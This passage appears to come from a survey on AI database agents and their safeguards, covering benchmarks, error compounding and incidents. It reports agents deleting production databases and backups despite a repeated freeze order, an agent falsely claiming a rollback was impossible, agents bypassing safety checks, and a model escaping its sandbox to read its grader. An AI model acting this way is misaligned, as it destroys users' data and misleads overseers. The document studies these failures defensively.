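A hybrid system answers a question with a fixed query when one fits and otherwise has a model write the SQL. Ganz and Perigaud recommend this for exploratory questions, and Wu considers it the natural next step. Wu would route each question by whether a template matches it, because a model's confidence is less reliable.

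Suppose 60 of 100 questions match a fixed query, and one of those 60 is answered wrongly. A less constrained model answers the other 40 and gets ten wrong.

| Source of the answer | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed query | 59 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Freer model | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Both together | 89 | 11 | 11% |

Instead of declining the 40 questions, the freer model answers 30 correctly and ten incorrectly. If each wrong answer does as much harm as *c* right ones do good, this is worthwhile only when *c* is below 3. If the interface does not mark which answers come from fixed queries and which from the model, users have no reason to trust one kind more than the other, and the fixed queries lose much of their value.

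A freer model's usual accuracy may also overstate its performance in this role. It receives only the questions that no fixed query covers, and some of those have no answer in the database. A system limited to fixed queries would correctly refuse them, but the freer model may write a plausible query anyway. Wu therefore suggests combining structural abstention with a confidence threshold for the freer model.

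Lee tried a version of this, in which the system could decline uncertain cases or send them to a larger model. The system handled 43 of the 80 test tasks correctly with this step and 45 without it. The difference is too small to show harm, but it gives no evidence of a benefit. Baidu's system sends unresolved questions to human experts instead of a freer model, and the experts' queries later help to improve the views. This is slower, but someone who knows the data writes each of those queries.

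Any hybrid also has to explain what its labels mean. Wu considers it an open problem to show that one kind of answer is more reliable without weakening trust in both. A label like Databricks' "Trusted" means that someone approved the query, but users also need to know whether the query answers their question. A restatement of the query beside the label would let them check.

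## Agents that plan and change data, 2025 to 2026

Someone who approves a fixed query knows which question the system will answer. A data agent's user is less certain of this, because the agent may run many queries and revise its plan several times before it replies. Some agents can also change records or use the tools that create and delete databases. NLMenu could delete records in the 1980s, but its user built the command word by word, whereas an agent chooses its own commands to reach a goal.

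Agents can handle requests that no template or definition covers, because they can look for the missing facts. But users have less reason to rely on the result. The plan changes at every step, so users cannot easily check a restatement of it. The agent may also take a different path when it gets the same request again, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Errors that change data can be harder to correct than a wrong figure, because a deleted record may be impossible to recover.

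### How errors compound

If an agent takes *n* independent steps, each right with probability *p*, and any wrong step makes the result wrong, the chance of a correct result is *p*ⁿ. Over 20 steps, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would succeed 82% of the time, and one that gets 95% right would succeed 36% of the time.

An agent can also repair some of its mistakes. If it repairs a share *d* of them, the chance of success becomes

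(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)ⁿ

If a task has 20 steps and *p* is 95%, repairing half the mistakes raises the chance of success to 60%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%.

The independence assumption is rarely true. If an agent starts by picking the wrong table of customers, it can carry out every later step correctly and still be working from the wrong data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly errors are distributed. The researchers ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or giving an employee access to an internal program. The agent talked to a simulated user and called tools that read and changed records. Automatic checks on the final records counted both missing and extra changes as failures.

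| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on nearly half of the tasks, and in about 36% of its runs on the rest. If every run had been independent and had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all 20 on only about 0.03% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, so a company that tried it a few times could easily mistake a task it sometimes completed for one it could do reliably.

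The number of steps did not predict success very well either. Retail tasks needed 4.4 actions on average and car insurance tasks needed 4.7, but 14 models averaged 58.8% on retail and 33.2% on car insurance. Booking tasks needed 8.8 actions, yet the models averaged 39.6% on them, which is higher than on car insurance. The formula is therefore useful for showing that long tasks are risky, but it poorly predicts how an agent will do on a particular task.

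### What agents get wrong in tests

Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their most prominent symptom. For Opus 5, 96.4% of failures involved a tool problem that the agent did not overcome, such as an unsuccessful lookup. Agents sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. In only 2.0% of Opus 5's failures, or about 0.7% of all its runs, the main problem was a change to the records that went through but was wrong. For o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, the figures were 27.8% of failures and about 22% of all runs. Newer models seem to make fewer of these errors. However, each run got only one label, so a run with a tool problem may also have left wrong records.

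The simulated users in that test had a fixed goal and answered questions helpfully. Each of the 600 tasks in *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) begins with an ambiguous request, such as one that uses the term "urgent care" when its definition is incomplete. A follow-up request then completes the task and can depend on changes made in the first part. GPT-5 completed both parts of 17.0% of the tasks when it could explore the database freely, and 8.7% when it had to follow a set dialogue.

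Changing data was easier than analysing it. GPT-5, working as an agent, completed the first part of 58.4% of the data management tasks and 15.6% of the analysis tasks. Huo and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard patterns that data changes follow. When the follow-up was included, the rates fell to 30.0% and 11.0%. In the set dialogue, much of GPT-5's difficulty came from asking poor questions. It did significantly better when the researchers gave it other models' clarifying exchanges with the simulated user. All seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

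An agent can change a database correctly and still make a bad decision. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of agents' decisions in a simulated New York food delivery company with 81 million orders and a database of 235 tables. Agents had to ban fraudulent accounts, divide up budgets and forecast costs. The simulation recorded facts hidden from the agents, such as which couriers had stolen orders, so the researchers could score a list of bans by the fraud losses it prevented, minus the revenue lost from honest customers.

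The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks. The top score on Spider 2.0-Snow, which tests writing single queries, had reached 96.7% by September 2026, so success at single queries does not carry over to this kind of work.

In one task, agents had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from the yearly budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra found places in the data where the company had withheld bonuses at random, estimated their effect and cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work. The method was sound, but it missed the purpose of the bonuses, which was to avoid paying higher surge rates. Its plan lost $86,281 in the simulation, whereas cutting every bonus equally would have saved about $400,000. Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose from the same prompt and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. Telling agents what the bonuses were for, and that the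 company had withheld some at random, raised the average score from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100. Much of the difficulty therefore came from missing information that the person making the request could have supplied.

Exploration can also improve assurance. Another task required agents to identify which customers were members when they received a discount. Contracts remained on record for weeks after a declined card had ended a customer's benefits, so 24 failed runs that relied on contract dates counted former members. GPT-6.1 Sol also began with the contract dates, but it checked them against the orders, found 1,057 orders from supposed members who had received no benefit, and started over.

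Agents' stated confidence was less useful. They gave ranges meant to contain the true figure 80% of the time, but only 44.8% did. In another task, GPT-6 Astra noted that its count might not be the figure requested, but submitted it anyway.

Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each model only once per task at each setting, and they kept the simulated records free of the contradictions that build up in real companies. They present the benchmark as a way to compare agents, not to estimate how well one would do in a particular company. The benchmark does not test the safeguards around an agent. *DSABench* (2026), which has 815 tasks across several hundred databases, explicitly leaves out production access control.

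### Deleted production databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 July.

SaaStr had not realised that the app's test and live versions shared one database. The agent ran its destructive commands after some queries came back empty. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capitals, but he gave it only in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, which nearly kept SaaStr from recovering the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database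 changes.

Within days, Replit announced separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development database by default. It also announced one-click restoration and a mode in which the agent could only discuss plans. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that even the new version could enforce a freeze.

Early in 2026, an agent deleted the system behind DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes using the agent to move another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the agent to erase the live system when it was supposed to clean up duplicates.

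Terraform can preview its changes with one command and carry them out with another. In the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a reader quotes Grigorev as admitting to letting the agent run both commands instead of personally reviewing the preview. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the deletion also removed the recovery snapshots, and that Claude had advised against putting the two sites on the same infrastructure. Grigorev later recovered the database.

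In April, the same kind of failure happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its volume-level backups with a single call to the hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data. In another case, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

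In these cases the agent had access to live data while doing work that should not have touched it. Instructions and warnings were weak protection. Prisma, which makes database tools, notes that the message blocking a dangerous command often includes the option that skips the check, and that agents then use it. Permissions inside the database would not have been enough either, because Grigorev's agent used Terraform and Crane's used the hosting company's interface, and both can remove a database without running SQL. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

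Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count also can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how often agents did similar work safely. The four cases above involved coding agents with administrator privileges. They are good evidence of what such access makes possible, but not of how often an agent for office staff would cause similar damage.

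### Closing accounts unused for two years

Some safeguards work equally well whether the model is right or wrong, because ordinary software enforces them. Suppose that a web hosting company has 10,000 customer accounts, and a manager tells an agent to "close accounts unused for two years". The agent writes

```sql
UPDATE Accounts
SET Status = 'closed'
WHERE LastLogin < DATE '2024-12-01';
```

The command closes 1,200 accounts, including 300 that the manager wanted to keep. Those 300 run websites that people still visit, but their owners have had no reason to log in. It is a valid command, the manager has the authority to close accounts, and all 1,200 fit one reasonable meaning of "unused".

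| Safeguard | How it works | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | the database rejects every command that changes data | any closure by the agent | a wrong list, which a person may then act on |
| Row-level permissions | the database limits the agent to certain rows, such as one region's customers | closing another region's accounts | closing the wrong accounts in the manager's region |
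| Typed operation | the agent can only call `close_account` with an account number, and fixed code checks each call | deleting a table, or closing an account with unpaid bills | 1,200 permitted calls, 300 of them unwanted |
| Transaction | the changes take effect together or not at all | closing 700 accounts and then crashing | a complete set of wrong changes |
| Branch with rollback | the agent works on a copy, and a person compares it with the original before merging | damage to live data during trial and error | wrong changes that the person accepts |
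| Preview | a person sees the affected rows first | a missing condition, which would list all 10,000 accounts | a list that looks plausible |

These safeguards check whether a change is permitted and complete, or let someone inspect or reverse it. Software cannot check the change against what the manager meant by "unused", so protecting the 300 websites depends on a person noticing the problem.

The preview gives the manager the best chance of catching the problem, but only if it shows the right facts. A list of names and login dates would support the agent's interpretation, because every date on it is more than two years old. A line saying that 300 of the sites had visitors last month would reveal the problem, but someone must have thought to include it. The preview should also state the rule the agent applied, "no login since 1 December 2024", instead of repeating the word "unused". Wu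 makes a similar point about financial figures in *Never the Number*, arguing that a confirmation that leaves out the accounting basis is worse than none because it creates false assurance.

An owner might log in after the manager approves the list but before the agent closes the accounts. The software should therefore close only accounts that are on the approved list and still meet the condition.

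The program can roll back the change only before it commits the transaction. After that, someone has to find and reopen the 300 accounts individually or restore an earlier copy of the database, which can also discard legitimate changes made since. Neither method recalls an email telling customers that their accounts have closed. A typed operation can reduce the harm by suspending each account for 30 days before closing it, which gives owners time to object.

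Row-level permissions can introduce a silent error. If the database skips rows that the agent is not allowed to see and does not report this, the agent may say it has closed every unused account when it has closed only those in one region.

### Proposals, copies and review afterwards

*Never the Number* extends Wu's rule for answers to actions. Under the extended rule, a model may influence which action the system proposes, but never which one it executes. Each intention the user confirms must correspond to exactly one effect, and the system must refuse unsupported requests instead of improvising something similar. Wu's best argument is that a wrong figure can be replaced later, but an executed action has already happened.

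Wu's rule limits the requests a system can handle. If nobody has written an operation for closing unused accounts, the manager must wait for a programmer. Wu has not built such a system and offers the rule as a hypothesis. The tests by Li and colleagues give some indirect evidence, because their agents could change records only through a list of 10 to 16 operations for each type of business. Even the best model failed a third of the time. A short list limits the kinds of damage an agent can do, but does not ensure that it picks the right operation. But the models in these tests could execute operations themselves, so they did not test the part of Wu's rule that separates proposing an operation from executing it.

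That part depends on people reading what they approve. Wu has no measurements of how often people approve carelessly or misunderstand the wording, and the benchmarks use simulated users. Grigorev had a preview and did not go through it, but that is one case. If people read half of their confirmations and notice half of the mismatches in those, confirmation stops only a quarter of unwanted actions. Asking for approval at every step could make this worse by giving people more to read.

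Another approach is to let the agent explore freely in a copy of the database. In 2025, some database researchers proposed redesigning databases for agents, with lightweight branches in which an agent could try many changes and discard most of them. The best argument for this is that trial and error finds solutions a single attempt would miss. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in about half of its runs but solved nine in ten tasks at least once. An agent exploring the hosting company's data could also discover that 300 of the sites still had visitors, and ask the manager about them before proposing anything.

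But someone or something has to recognise the successful attempt. The benchmark used hidden checks for this, but a company would need its own tests or a person willing to compare many versions of the database. Copies also contain the same personal data as the original, and the live data may change before anyone merges the result. The copies must be properly isolated too. While Tomitsuka and colleagues were developing their benchmark, a model escaped from a poorly isolated environment and read the code that graded it.

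The third position is to give the agent broad freedom to act and have people review the results afterwards. The best argument for this is that human attention is scarce, and reviewing finished work once takes less of it than approving dozens of steps. Many changes are also small and easy to reverse. SaaStr, Grigorev and PocketOS all got their data back, but PocketOS's customers went without its software for 30 hours, and in two of the three cases the deletion included backups. This approach therefore needs backups that the agent cannot reach.

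Reviewers also need records that the agent did not write. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after valid changes, so a normal ending was a poor sign of success. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the damage it had caused was reversible. Some mistakes may never appear in any record. If an agent bans an honest customer, the company does not find out how much that customer would have spent. *Argo-Bench* could count such losses only because it simulated the customers.
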